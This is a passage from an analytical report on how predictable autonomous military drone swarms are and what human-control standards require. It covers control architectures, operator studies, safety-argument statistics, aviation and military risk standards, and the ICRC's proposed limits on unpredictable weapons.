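Perdix operators told the drone swarm what to do as well as where to do it. Like a sports coach, they called "plays", such as watching over a particular field, and the drones worked out how to run them. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office, operators could predict the swarm's behaviour because the drones could not change the plays.

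Limiting a swarm to a library of plays rules out any other play, at least until someone updates the software. It does not determine how the drones will run a play or whether the play suits the situation. In the Melbourne light show, for example, the drones were allowed to descend if they had trouble, and most of them came down in the harbour.

Permitted behaviours can also combine badly. If each drone may circle a vehicle it finds and call others to help, the whole swarm could gather around one lorry on a narrow road and block traffic, although no play includes blocking traffic. With some libraries, the drones can also switch plays themselves. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe drones that change from searching to tracking, or even targeting, once they find the object they are looking for. An operator who orders a search with such a library has to treat an attack as a possible outcome.

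### Comparing control architectures

Choosing behaviours from a library is one of the four control architectures that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare, along with centralized, hierarchical and ensemble-level control. They rank the four on five attributes. The broad pattern is as follows:

| Attribute | What it means | Architectures that tend to do better |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | How well the operator can foresee how the swarm will interpret and carry out an instruction | Simpler ones, such as centralized control; also behavioural control |
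| Resilience | How well the swarm keeps going after losing drones or communications | Ensemble-level and behavioural |
| Influence | How far the operator can step in and change what the swarm is doing | Centralized and hierarchical |
| Speed | How quickly the swarm acts on a command | Ensemble-level and behavioural |
| Sophistication | How technologically advanced the swarm or its units are | Ensemble-level and behavioural |

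No architecture is best in every respect, and more predictable ones tend to be less resilient. Centralized control makes surprises unlikely because a person gives fairly detailed commands, but it depends on one drone to pass them on. Under ensemble-level control, the drones keep revising their plan as conditions get worse, which makes the swarm resilient but its actions hard to foresee.

Behavioural control partly avoids this trade-off, because the drones can respond to losses by choosing from a library of known behaviours, as long as one of them suits the situation.

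The trade-off between resilience and predictability is mostly about how a swarm carries out its task. Resilience can make individual drones less predictable while making the swarm as a whole more predictable. If 90 drones take over the search strips of ten lost ones, their paths become harder to predict, but the area they will cover becomes easier to predict. Someone who needs to know whether the search will be finished may therefore prefer the resilient swarm.

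Ekelhof and Persi Paoli think the right balance depends on the mission. Resilience and speed may matter most when a swarm has to overwhelm air defences, but predictability may matter more than speed in an attack on soft targets, which have little protection.

The ranking is the researchers' own judgement rather than a measurement. They call it relative, not absolute, and assume that the swarm's size, surroundings and everything else stay the same. No group of swarm developers has endorsed the five attributes. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which architecture is likely to be more predictable, but it can't show whether even the most predictable one is predictable enough to use near a town.

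### Halving the area and the time

Limits on area and duration apply under any architecture, and a simple model gives a rough idea of how much they reduce the danger to civilians. Count an encounter each time a drone comes close enough to a civilian to examine that person, or their vehicle, as a possible target. If encounters occur at a steady rate *r* per square kilometre per hour, then

expected encounters = *r* × area × time

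With *r* = 0.8, an area of 25 square kilometres and a mission of half an hour, the expected number of encounters with civilians is 10. Halving the area reduces it to 5, and halving the time as well reduces it to 2.5. If one encounter in a hundred leads to an attack, the average number of attacks falls from 0.1 per mission to 0.025.

That reduction is worthwhile, but an encounter is still likely. If encounters happen independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%. To cut that chance to 5% with a half-hour mission, the commander would have to shrink the area to about 0.13 square kilometres.

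The formula also assumes that the number of drones shrinks with the area. If all 100 drones crowd into half the space, each square kilometre gets twice as many passes, so *r* doubles and the smaller area brings no benefit. Only the shorter mission reduces the expected number, which is then 5 instead of 2.5.

The assumption that civilians are evenly spread is probably the least realistic. Suppose a village in the eastern half accounts for nine of the ten expected encounters. The expected number of encounters in a 15-minute mission is then 0.5 over the western half and 4.5 over the eastern half. Both missions halve the area and the time, so the choice of which half to search matters more than the reduction in area and time.

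### Harm inside the limits

A swarm could stay in its assigned area, finish on time, run only the play its operator called and make a single attack, on a truck that matches its target profile but is carrying a family out of the area. The attack would break none of the commander's limits, because none of them distinguishes the family's truck from an army truck.

Under the ICRC's reading of the law, launching the swarm could itself have been unlawful. The ICRC classes an attack as indiscriminate if users activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle where they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. A commander therefore can't defend the launch just by showing that the swarm obeyed its limits.

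Perdix put few people at risk partly because of where the box was. Popular Science's *The Pentagon’s new drone swarm heralds a future of autonomous war machines* describes the site as an empty part of California. The same box over a town would have contained the drones just as well, but the planners would have needed to know much more about who was underneath.

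## What human operators can foresee

A swarm can be predictable to its designers but not to its operator. The designers can learn how it behaves by simulating the same mission thousands of times. The operator usually gets one attempt and has to judge what the next command will do, often from information that is several seconds old.

### Four ways to steer a swarm

*Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015), a survey of the field, describes four ways for a person to control a swarm. The operator can switch the swarm from one behaviour to another, as the Perdix operators did when they called plays, or change a parameter, such as the distance drones keep from one another. The operator can also steer a few drones, called leaders, and rely on the others to react to them. The fourth way is to alter the virtual environment, for example by placing a digital beacon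 on the map that makes nearby drones start searching.

In most of these methods, the operator changes a rule or condition, and the swarm's movement results from how the drones react to it and to each other. Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021), in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, show how this can mislead an operator even with only two drones. The drones hover 100 metres apart, and the operator sets their separation to 50 metres. Each flies towards the other at 10 metres per second and starts braking when they are 50 metres apart. If each brakes at 10 metres per second squared, they overshoot to 40 metres, back away to 60, and keep moving back and forth between those distances.

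If an operator halved the drones' acceleration to steady them, they would take longer to stop and would swing between 30 and 70 metres. Better flight software could damp the swings, but the operator would still need to know how the software reacts to the new setting.

Leaders have a similar problem, because their influence has to spread through the swarm. Kolling and colleagues review experiments in which people had better control when robots could recognise a leader and copy its heading than when the leader only shifted its neighbours' average heading. But the second method worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors.

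Switching behaviours seems the easiest method for beginners. *Human-Swarm Interaction*, by Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, compared it with placing virtual beacons, and untrained operators did better at a foraging task by switching behaviours.

Brown, Kerman and Goodrich argue in *Human-Swarm Interactions Based on Managing Attractors* that people should manage a swarm's attractors instead of its individual robots. An attractor is a state that a system settles into and returns to after a small disturbance. A flock flying in one direction or a rotating ring can be an attractor. An operator who knows the attractors can forecast where the swarm will end up, but only if the swarm has time to settle.

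### Neglect benevolence

Suppose an operator orders 100 drones to fly north, and each drone misjudges north by a different amount. The drones scatter at first, but each keeps turning towards the average heading of its neighbours, so they would soon fly in roughly the same direction if the operator did nothing. But after five seconds the operator sees them scattering and repeats the order. Every drone makes a new error, and the averaging starts again with the drones further apart. After a few such corrections, the swarm has split into groups that are out of range of one another and can no longer align their headings.

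Researchers call the benefit of leaving a swarm alone until it settles "neglect benevolence." But designers usually assume that a robot working independently does worse the longer the operator ignores it.

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, asked 21 people to steer 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together helped. Each person did the task under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture took 10 seconds to come back. The last had the same delays, but the display also projected where each robot would be by the time the operator could see a command take effect.

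| Condition | Average number of commands | Connectivity | Average targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with projected positions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

A swarm with higher connectivity, a measure of how well its robots are linked, is less likely to split. The delay made people wait between commands, which helped the swarm stay together. But people also found fewer targets, presumably because they were steering with old information.

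The experiment is therefore good evidence that frequent commands loosen a swarm, but weaker evidence that waiting improves the result. Kolling and colleagues write that operators who gave frequent commands in a target search performed worse, but on average, operators gave the most commands and found the most targets when there was no delay. With the projected positions, operators recovered most of the loss caused by the delay, and the remaining difference from the undelayed condition was not statistically significant.

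Waiting can also save time when nothing is at risk of splitting. Suppose a drone flies towards its place in a formation at a speed, in metres per second, equal to a tenth of the remaining distance in metres. It has 100 metres to go when the operator decides on a new formation, in which its place is halfway along its present route. If the operator gives the order at once, the drone slows down as it approaches and takes about 39 seconds to get within a metre. If the operator waits 7 seconds, the drone is just passing its new place when the order arrives. (This ignores momentum.)

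In a real swarm, the drones would pass their new places at different moments, so the best time to give the order is a compromise that is hard to judge by eye. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gives an algorithm for calculating the best moment. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to approximate it. Displays that show how close the swarm is to agreement can help them.

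### Recognising what a swarm is doing

An operator who waits for a swarm to settle must be able to tell when it has. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, tested how well people recognise three common behaviours: gathering at a point, flocking and spreading out. They showed 72 people 20-second videos of 2,048 simulated robots. In most videos, some robots followed one of the behaviours while the rest moved at random. The share of random robots rose each time a viewer answered correctly.

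*Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, 2017) reports that people could still name the behaviour, on average, when 85% of the robots moved at random and only about 300 followed the rule. Gathering was the easiest to recognise. Longer viewing helped with flocking, probably because the robots needed time to start moving in the same direction. Several viewers reported that they unfocused their eyes and looked for a pattern in the whole group.

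Viewers recognised when every robot was moving at random less often than they recognised any of the three behaviours. That could matter more to an operator than the 85%, because someone who sees patterns in random movement may not notice that a swarm has stopped coordinating.

### Forecasting where a swarm will go

People are much worse at saying where a swarm will be. A second experiment, reported in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016), compared four displays of a simulated swarm. Walker's dissertation gives the details. Each of 26 people watched 256 robots for 30 seconds at a time and drew the outline they expected the swarm to have at the end. The score was the area where the drawn and actual outlines overlapped, divided by the total area they covered together. For example, drawing a square swarm at the right size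 but a third of its width too far to one side scores 50%.

The average score was 66% when the robots spread out, 43% when they gathered and 40% when they flocked. These averages include forecasts that people made shortly before the end. For forecasts made in the first 15 seconds, the scores were 63%, 34% and 25%. Walker points out that small drawing errors lower the score more when the swarm covers a small area, which partly explains the low scores for gathering and flocking. Even so, a forecast that overlaps so little with the flock's real position would be a poor basis for deciding whether the flock will pass over a village.

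The displays differed in how much they showed:

| Display | Numbers sent per update | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Position and heading of every robot | 768 | 50.5% |
| Centre of the swarm and two ellipses, one around all the robots and one around the middle half | 34 | 51.2% |
| Up to eight robots on the swarm's edge | up to 16 | 45.5% |
| Selected robots spread through the swarm | varies | 46.9% |

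People who saw only the centre and the ellipses forecast as well as people who saw every robot, although most participants preferred to see every robot. This result is probably the clearest experimental support for showing operators the group instead of the individual robots.

A summary can also omit information the operator needs. Walker had 21 people steer 256 simulated robots past obstacles to a goal. They reached it about as quickly with the summary ellipses as with the full display, but estimated the swarm's heading less accurately because the ellipses did not show it.

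Summaries may work partly because people cannot follow many objects at once. Mobility Engineering's *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, which describes a study by Tufts University and the US Army's Soldier Center, puts the limit at about three to five moving objects. People tend to see a larger number as a group, and can quickly estimate its average position and direction. In the study, 24 people watched small groups of triangles move in straight lines, arcs or waves until they disappeared from view, then clicked to show how they expected the hidden group to move. It made little difference whether the triangles moved in lockstep or followed a leader.

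These estimates of the average can be biased. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* mentions an earlier finding that people place the centre of a stationary group too far in the direction the group seems to be heading.

Practice helps people foresee what a swarm will do. In one experiment that Kolling and colleagues describe, people chose whether to tell a simulated swarm to spread out or gather in order to cover as much ground as possible among obstacles. Their choices improved from 60% correct to 80% over 50 trials. Guessing would be right about half the time, so they began with little idea of what the swarm would do.

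### Forecasts from a formal model

If people forecast poorly by eye, software can do some of the forecasting for them. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) gave operators forecasts from a model that ran during the mission. The model was a Markov chain like those used earlier to forecast how many drones are searching, except that its state could change at any moment, not just at fixed steps.

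Sixty people each ran two simulated delivery missions, one with the forecasts and one without. They had six minutes and £2,000 to deliver 40 parcels with between four and ten drones. Using more drones was faster but cost more. The display showed the time by which the mission had a 99% probability of being finished, according to the model, and how that time would change if the operator added or removed a drone.

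With the forecasts, operators completed an average of 39.55 deliveries instead of 38.80, and took 314 seconds instead of 329. The cost per delivery and their reported workload barely changed.

The gain was real but small, at less than one extra delivery and about 5% less time. Deliveries had little room to improve, because people completed nearly all of them without help. The experiment also suited the model. Abioye and colleagues removed random drone failures to spare participants the stress of unexpected losses, and deliberately made costs hard to predict without the model. They did not test what happens when the forecast is wrong. This is a serious gap for combat, where an operator might keep trusting a predicted completion time after jamming has made the model's assumptions false.

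### One commander and a hundred robots

The best field evidence comes from OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. In its final exercise, in November 2021, a team sent a mixed swarm of small drones and ground vehicles through a mock town at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

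The commander wore a virtual reality headset and could not see the real robots. The commander ordered tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building, rather than driving the robots. Software could then choose nearby robots with the right equipment, so the commander could order an inspection without knowing which ones would carry it out. Adams told Oregon State University that commanders could also slightly adjust a tactic.

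Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload mainly from wearable sensors, and only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates indicated overload. At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour out of 17 hours. They also report that workload often crossed the overload threshold, so the overload came in many short spells. The percentage does not show whether those spells came when a mistake would have mattered most.

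The study had only two commanders, both of whom had helped to develop the system and used its interface for several hours a week, so an ordinary soldier might find the job harder. The team had also planned the missions in advance and tested the plans in simulation. During the exercise, other people changed the drones' batteries and reactivated drones that simulated enemies had knocked out. The results show that one trained person can direct about 100 robots with a good deal of preparation and support. The study measured workload and performance but did not test how well the commanders could predict what the robots would do.

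Swarms also lose drones in combat, and this affects the operator. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. When a clip had slightly fewer drones than the one before, people tended to report at least as much workload as if they had been watching the smaller number all along. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but people made more mistakes after an increase of eight or more drones.

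The effects were modest, and Hunt and colleagues note that software could do most of this monitoring. Operators would then spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems, which the experiment did not test.

### From simulations to combat

These studies support giving operators group-level commands and displays, at least for moving a swarm, keeping it together and finishing a set of tasks. The perceptual findings probably apply to military operators too, since soldiers' eyes have much the same limits as volunteers'. The scores are less likely to apply, because soldiers would have more training than volunteers in a short experiment but would also face enemies who try to mislead them.

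Recognising targets was also far easier in the OFFSET exercise than it would be in combat. Printed codes stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and a robot identified them by reading the code and looking it up. A commander therefore had little need to worry that the swarm would mistake a civilian for a fighter. In a real attack, such mistakes are among the hardest things to foresee.

Combat also makes waiting more dangerous. With the 10-second delays in the 2012 experiment, an operator would see a bus enter the search area 10 seconds late, and an order to stop would take another 10 seconds to arrive. Even if the operator reacted instantly, drones flying at 20 metres per second would cover 400 metres in that time. Holding back commands may keep the swarm together, but an operator used to waiting could be slow to intervene when the swarm needs to be stopped.

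Ukrainian units have usually flown drones in teams of three, which is few enough for one person to follow each drone by eye. The combat record of these teams is therefore little evidence of whether an operator can foresee what a hundred drones will do.

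## What a safety argument has to predict

Before launching a swarm, someone usually has to make a safety argument, which is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The predictions it needs depend on the claim being defended. Showing that most drones will finish their mission takes quite different evidence from showing that none will bomb the wrong truck.

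### Claims, evidence and assumptions

Engineers start from a main claim, such as "no bomb fragment will land outside the search area", and divide it into smaller claims that they can check. They might claim that each drone measures its position to within 50 metres, that its software blocks any release less than 200 metres from the boundary, and that fragments land within 150 metres of the release point. Flight logs, code reviews and blast tests can serve as evidence.

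The argument also rests on assumptions, for instance that the satellite signals are genuine. If an enemy fakes them and shifts every drone's estimated position by 3 kilometres, the blast tests are still accurate but the main claim is false. Assumptions are a particular problem for systems that use AI. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) describes gaps that engineers still have to close before they can assure such systems as well as conventional safety-critical ones.

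### Claims about the total and claims about every drone

If each drone finishes independently with probability 0.9, at least 80 of 100 drones will finish on about 99.9% of missions. This doesn't imply that no drone leaves the area. Up to 20 drones may not finish, and those could land safely or fly into the next town. Even if all 100 finish, one may have crossed the boundary and come back.

The reverse implication also fails, because drones that never take off never leave the area. A safety argument that includes both claims needs separate evidence for each.

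A larger swarm makes it easier to forecast the percentage that finish but harder to guarantee that no drone leaves. Suppose each of N drones has a probability q of leaving the area. Then

chance that at least one drone leaves ≤ N × q

This bound holds however the drones are correlated, because adding up their separate probabilities counts a mission more than once if several drones leave on it. A q just under 0.0001 guarantees that the chance of any drone leaving stays below 1% for 100 drones, but for 1,000 drones q must be ten times lower.

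Engineers often set much stricter targets for dangerous failures than for unfinished missions. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, the 2026 design for search swarms, uses targets based on civil aviation. The swarm may fail to detect what it is looking for up to once in 1,000 hours. An uncontrolled crash of one drone must happen less than once in 10 million hours, and a collision of several drones less than once in a billion hours. If the crash target applies to each drone separately, a swarm of 100 drones could meet it and still average almost one crash per 100,000 hours of swarm flight.

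The designers rely on a monitor in each drone, rather than on predicting the swarm's coordination software, to meet the crash target. The monitor runs on separate hardware, checks the drone's motors, battery, navigation and radio link, and can make the drone slow down, land or return to base. The designers calculate that it must catch more than 99.91% of flight-critical faults. They have not yet built or flown the system. Such a monitor wouldn't prevent wrong attacks, since a drone can bomb a bus while its motors, navigation and radio are working properly.

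### A rare error in a large swarm

In the running example, each drone attacks a wrong object with probability 0.001 per flight. If the drones err independently, the chance that all 100 avoid a wrong attack is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one wrong attack is therefore 9.5% per mission. Over ten missions it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Even if each drone is right 999 times in 1,000, a swarm of 100 will probably attack something it shouldn't within ten missions. A swarm of 1,000 runs the same risk in a single mission.

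Now compare a swarm in which all 100 drones err together on one mission in 1,000:

| | Drones err independently | All drones err together |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrong attacks per mission | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of any wrong attack on one mission | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| Chance of any wrong attack in ten missions | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more wrong attacks on one mission | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ | 0.1% |

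Two swarms can average the same number of wrong attacks per mission even if the drones err together in one and independently in the other. Which swarm is acceptable depends on what the safety rule limits. If it limits the average, both pass or both fail. If at most 1% of missions may include a wrong attack, only the swarm whose drones err together may pass. If at most one mission in a million may include ten or more wrong attacks, only the swarm whose drones err independently may pass.

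A limit on the average is easy to state and to add up across missions, but on its own it seems inadequate for swarms, because it allows a rare disaster as readily as scattered single errors. The disaster is also harder to predict from past missions. The operator of the swarm whose drones err together would have a 99% chance of seeing no errors in ten missions.

*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) recommends assessing risks for both single robots and the swarm. It adopts ten questions from earlier work by Hunt and Hauert, three about single robots and seven about the swarm. One question is whether individual robots can cause physical harm, and another is whether the swarm's emergent behaviour can.

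Decentralised control removes the danger of losing a central controller, but drones that make their own decisions can still run the same faulty program. Winfield and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that a swarm has no common-mode failure point because its control is completely decentralised. A safety argument that relied on this claim would leave out the case where all 100 drones err together.

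### How many tests a claim needs

If the true rate of wrong attacks is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent flights is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.001, testers need enough flights that a rate of 0.001 would have produced a clean record at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

This is where the figure of about 3,000 flights comes from. If one wrong attack occurs during the tests, the requirement rises to about 4,700. Showing that fewer than 1% of missions include a wrong attack takes about 30,000 flights without one, because each drone's rate of wrong attacks then has to be below about 0.0001.

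If the drones always err together, 30 missions with 100 drones each count as 30 independent trials, not 3,000. A clean record would then show only that joint errors happen on fewer than about 10% of missions, and a swarm that errs together once in 1,000 missions would have a clean record 97% of the time. If the correlation between wrong attacks is 0.1, the 30 missions would count as roughly 275 trials under the earlier formula for the effective number of drones.

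Ruling out a joint error rate above 0.001 would take about 3,000 missions, or more than eight years of testing at one a day.

The FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for rocket operators, states that a statistically valid analysis must account for the size of the sample, how far the data apply to the system being analyzed, and how homogeneous the data are. Counting 30 missions as 3,000 trials without checking for correlation would probably fail that standard.

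The number of test flights needed also depends heavily on the required confidence. In the guidance, the FAA calculates that demonstrating a failure rate of 8 in a million flights at 50% confidence takes 87,000 flights without a failure. At 95% confidence, it would take about 375,000.

Engineers can learn more from each test by provoking the dangerous situation. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports 140 deliberate attempts to force a collision between robots. The software detected every attempt, on average 3.2 seconds ahead, and no robots collided. If the attempts were independent and typical of real collision courses, the software misses at most about 2.1% of them, at 95% confidence.

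Suppose other evidence shows that robots get onto a collision course once in 100 missions. Multiplying the two rates gives less than about one collision in 4,700 missions. Showing this from missions alone would take about 14,000 missions without a collision. The calculation works only if the forced collisions resemble those that would happen in use. The method also depended heavily on the robots' hardware, and the engineers needed extensive field data even though it had worked in simulation.

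### AERoS and the cloakroom swarm

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a six-stage method for building a safety argument about emergent behaviour. The method adapts guidance on machine learning, because existing robot standards cover the safety of individual robots but not swarm-level hazards. The worked example is a cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests, where robots collect, store and return jackets in small boxes.

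The method begins with scoping. Engineers describe the building, the robots, the group behaviour they want and the hazards, such as robots blocking an important route. They trace how one robot's failure could affect its neighbours and then the whole swarm, and from this derive the swarm's safety requirements.

The researchers made these requirements measurable, with separate versions for normal operation, partial failures and the worst acceptable case. Fewer than 10% of the cloakroom robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, and every robot outside it must move at least once every 100 seconds. Robots must travel slower than 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked all but one in simulation.

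The 10% limit applies to the total, while the 100-second limit applies to each robot. With 50 robots, four could stand in front of a fire exit all evening without breaking the 10% limit. The 100-second limit would make them move, but they could just move back and forth in front of the same exit.

Some of the example thresholds would be almost impossible to test. One allows less than a 0.1% increase in high-impact collisions when communications fail on 10% of the robots. Even if the swarm normally had one such collision a day, a 0.1% increase would add only one collision in 1,000 days, while chance alone would typically shift the total by about 32.

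The third stage, data management, determines what information each robot may use and what the tests must include. The cloakroom robots can exchange data only within 5 metres. The simulations must cover different environments and kinds of failure. A box counts as delivered only if all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone.

Engineers then write the rules for individual robots and test whether the group behaviour they want emerges. In the fifth stage, verification, they check that behaviour against the safety requirements. Simulations or physical tests are suitable for studying a failed wheel motor, because its physics is hard to capture in a formal model. A probabilistic model, by contrast, can estimate how long robots stay stationary.

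In the last stage, deployment, the engineers install the program on the real robots, record how they expect real use to differ from the tests, and try the system in realistic conditions with a way to shut down the whole swarm. Each of the six stages produces part of the safety case.

AERoS is useful for making sure that engineers consider the swarm as a whole, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough. One of its example requirements is only that engineers repeat simulations "a sufficient number of times". Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they have not covered robots that learn and the method still needs a worked example of the entire process.

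### What happened when researchers tested the cloakroom

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested a cloakroom swarm of five robots in an arena 3.7 metres square. To keep the fire exit clear, they required that no robot enter a red zone in front of it, and that at most one robot at a time be in the surrounding amber zone.

The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations and ten detailed ones, each covering 200 seconds, and used the results to build mathematical models of the swarm. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach, to look for violations, and ran five trials with real robots. The robots broke the red-zone rule at every level of testing. This is unsurprising because they searched by moving in random directions and their program had no instruction to avoid the exit.

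The detailed simulations predicted the violation but underestimated its extent:

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |

Part of the difference may be chance, because physical trials were too expensive to run more than five. Five were still enough to refute the claim that no robot enters the red zone, since a single entry refutes it. If no robot had entered in any of the five, the trials would have supported the claim only very weakly, showing at 95% confidence that robots enter the zone on fewer than about 45% of runs.

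The swarm also had only five robots, so the limit of "fewer than 10%" meant none, and a claim about the total became a claim about every robot. To meet the fire-exit rule, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon, programming the robots to avoid it, and repeating the tests.

### Casualty limits for rocket launches

US rules for commercial rocket launches use several limits at once. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), caps the expected number of casualties among the general public at 0.0001 per launch. It also caps each person's probability of becoming a casualty at one in a million. If 10,000 people each faced that probability, the launch would meet the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties would be 0.01, which is 100 times the collective limit.

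Operators must also guard against rare disasters. One option is to show that no reasonably foreseeable kind of failure has more than 0.001 conditional expected casualties, which the FAA defines as

expected casualties from the failure ÷ probability of the failure

Suppose a failure has a probability of 0.01 and would injure an average of 0.005 people if it happened. It adds only 0.00005 to the expected casualties, but dividing that by the failure's probability gives a conditional value of 0.005, five times the threshold. Making the failure rarer would not lower this value, which is calculated as if the failure had already happened. The operator would have to reduce the harm, use a system that can abort the flight, or demonstrate that the vehicle is reliable enough.

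These launch rules don't apply to weapons, but they give a sense of scale. If each wrong attack injures two people on average, the 100-drone swarm has 0.2 expected casualties per mission, 2,000 times the collective limit for a launch. To meet that limit, the wrong-attack rate would have to be 0.0000005 per drone flight. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about six million independent flights without a wrong attack. The conditional expected casualties, given at least one wrong attack, would be about 2 if the drones err one at a time and 200 if they all err together.

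The FAA also describes a risk profile, a curve showing the probability of at least N casualties for each N. The area under the curve equals the expected number of casualties. A similar curve for wrong attacks shows the difference between the two swarms. If the drones err independently, the probability is 9.5% for at least one wrong attack, 0.46% for at least two and 0.015% for at least three. If they all err together, the probability is 0.1% for every N from one to 100. Each set of probabilities adds up to 0.1, the average number of wrong attacks.

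### Hazard categories in MIL-STD-882E

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US military standard known as MIL-STD-882E, uses a matrix to rate the risk of a possible mishap as low, medium, serious or high, based on its severity and probability. Severity ranges from negligible to catastrophic, and probability from improbable (below one in a million) to frequent (at least one in ten). The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation, and sets no fixed limit.

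The risk rating can depend on whether engineers count flights or missions. Suppose each drone has a 0.0001 chance of making a fatal wrong attack per flight. The hazard is then "remote" per drone flight, and the risk is serious. In a mission with 100 independent drones, the chance that at least one makes such an attack is just under 1%, so the hazard is "occasional" per mission and the risk is high. The Department of Defense lets programmes choose the unit of exposure, but they must document their numerical definitions. Under its guidance, they should also define the size of the fleet.

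If all 100 drones err together on one mission in 10,000, the hazard is "remote" even when counted per mission, so the matrix rates the risk as only "serious", although that mission could kill a hundred people or more. The standard doesn't distinguish one death from a hundred because a single death is already in its top severity category, "catastrophic". A programme can get approval for tailored categories, and for swarms it probably should.

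MIL-STD-882E also covers only some of the harm an attack can do to civilians. It defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm, which seems to include a drone striking a bus it mistook for an army truck. The definition probably excludes civilian deaths that a commander expected when ordering a strike on a real army truck. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets separate testing requirements for autonomous weapons.

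The standard may change. According to a 2024 presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, a working group had identified 62 gaps in it and a revision was under consideration. A May supplement from the Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to the 2012 version.

### Matching claims to predictability

The table uses the 100-drone swarm. The claims about technical predictability assume that the tests matched the conditions of the mission.

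| Type of claim | Example | Predictability it needs | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | At least 80 drones finish | Collective-level, including how strongly failures are correlated | Repeated tests of the whole swarm |
| Average | No more than 0.1 wrong attacks per mission on average | Technical predictability of the units' error rate; correlation does not change the average | Many flights, with enough separate missions to allow for correlation |
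| Every unit | No drone leaves the area | Unit-level, but only for this one outcome and not for each path | Enforced operating limits, and tests that try to break them |
| Any harm | At most 1% of missions include a wrong attack | A very low unit error rate, or collective-level knowledge of how errors cluster | About 30,000 clean independent flights, or about 300 clean independent missions |
| Worst case | No mission has more than six wrong attacks | Collective-level, for shared failures | A physical cap, such as loading only six bombs that each drone can drop once |
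| Particular place | No drone attacks the school | Unit-level, for attacks at that place | A tested exclusion zone with a margin for position errors and fragments |
| Effects | Fewer than 0.0001 expected casualties per mission | Predictability of effects | Error rates, weapon tests and current data on who is in the area |

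## What human-control standards require

A swarm could meet every claim in its safety argument and still be unlawful to launch. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires commanders to attack only military targets and to do everything feasible to verify them. They must also call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human-control standards apply these duties to weapons that select their own targets. The main standards mostly concern a weapon's effects, and none requires anyone to predict the path of a particular drone. They differ over how well people must also understand the weapon.

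### The ICRC's position on unpredictable weapons

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", whether because of their design or their use. A swarm with unpredictable flight paths could satisfy this rule over empty sea but fail it over a town, even if it always finished 90% of its tasks, because the commander might not know who was near the targets.

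Since the ICRC wants people to explain the effects as well as predict them, a long test record like the valley swarm's would probably not be enough.

The ICRC did not specify how much prediction is sufficient, but it recommended limiting the area, duration and scale of use, partly so that people can exercise judgement "in relation to a specific attack". Much of the dispute about swarms depends on whether a mission with 100 drones counts as one attack or many.

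Al-Monitor (2026) reported a slightly different definition in August, when the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president jointly appealed for new rules. It covers weapons whose operators "cannot adequately predict, anticipate the effects of the use of force". It does not mention explanation, but it makes clear that the operator has to be able to foresee the effects, so a designer's private simulations would not be enough.

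### The UN expert group's text

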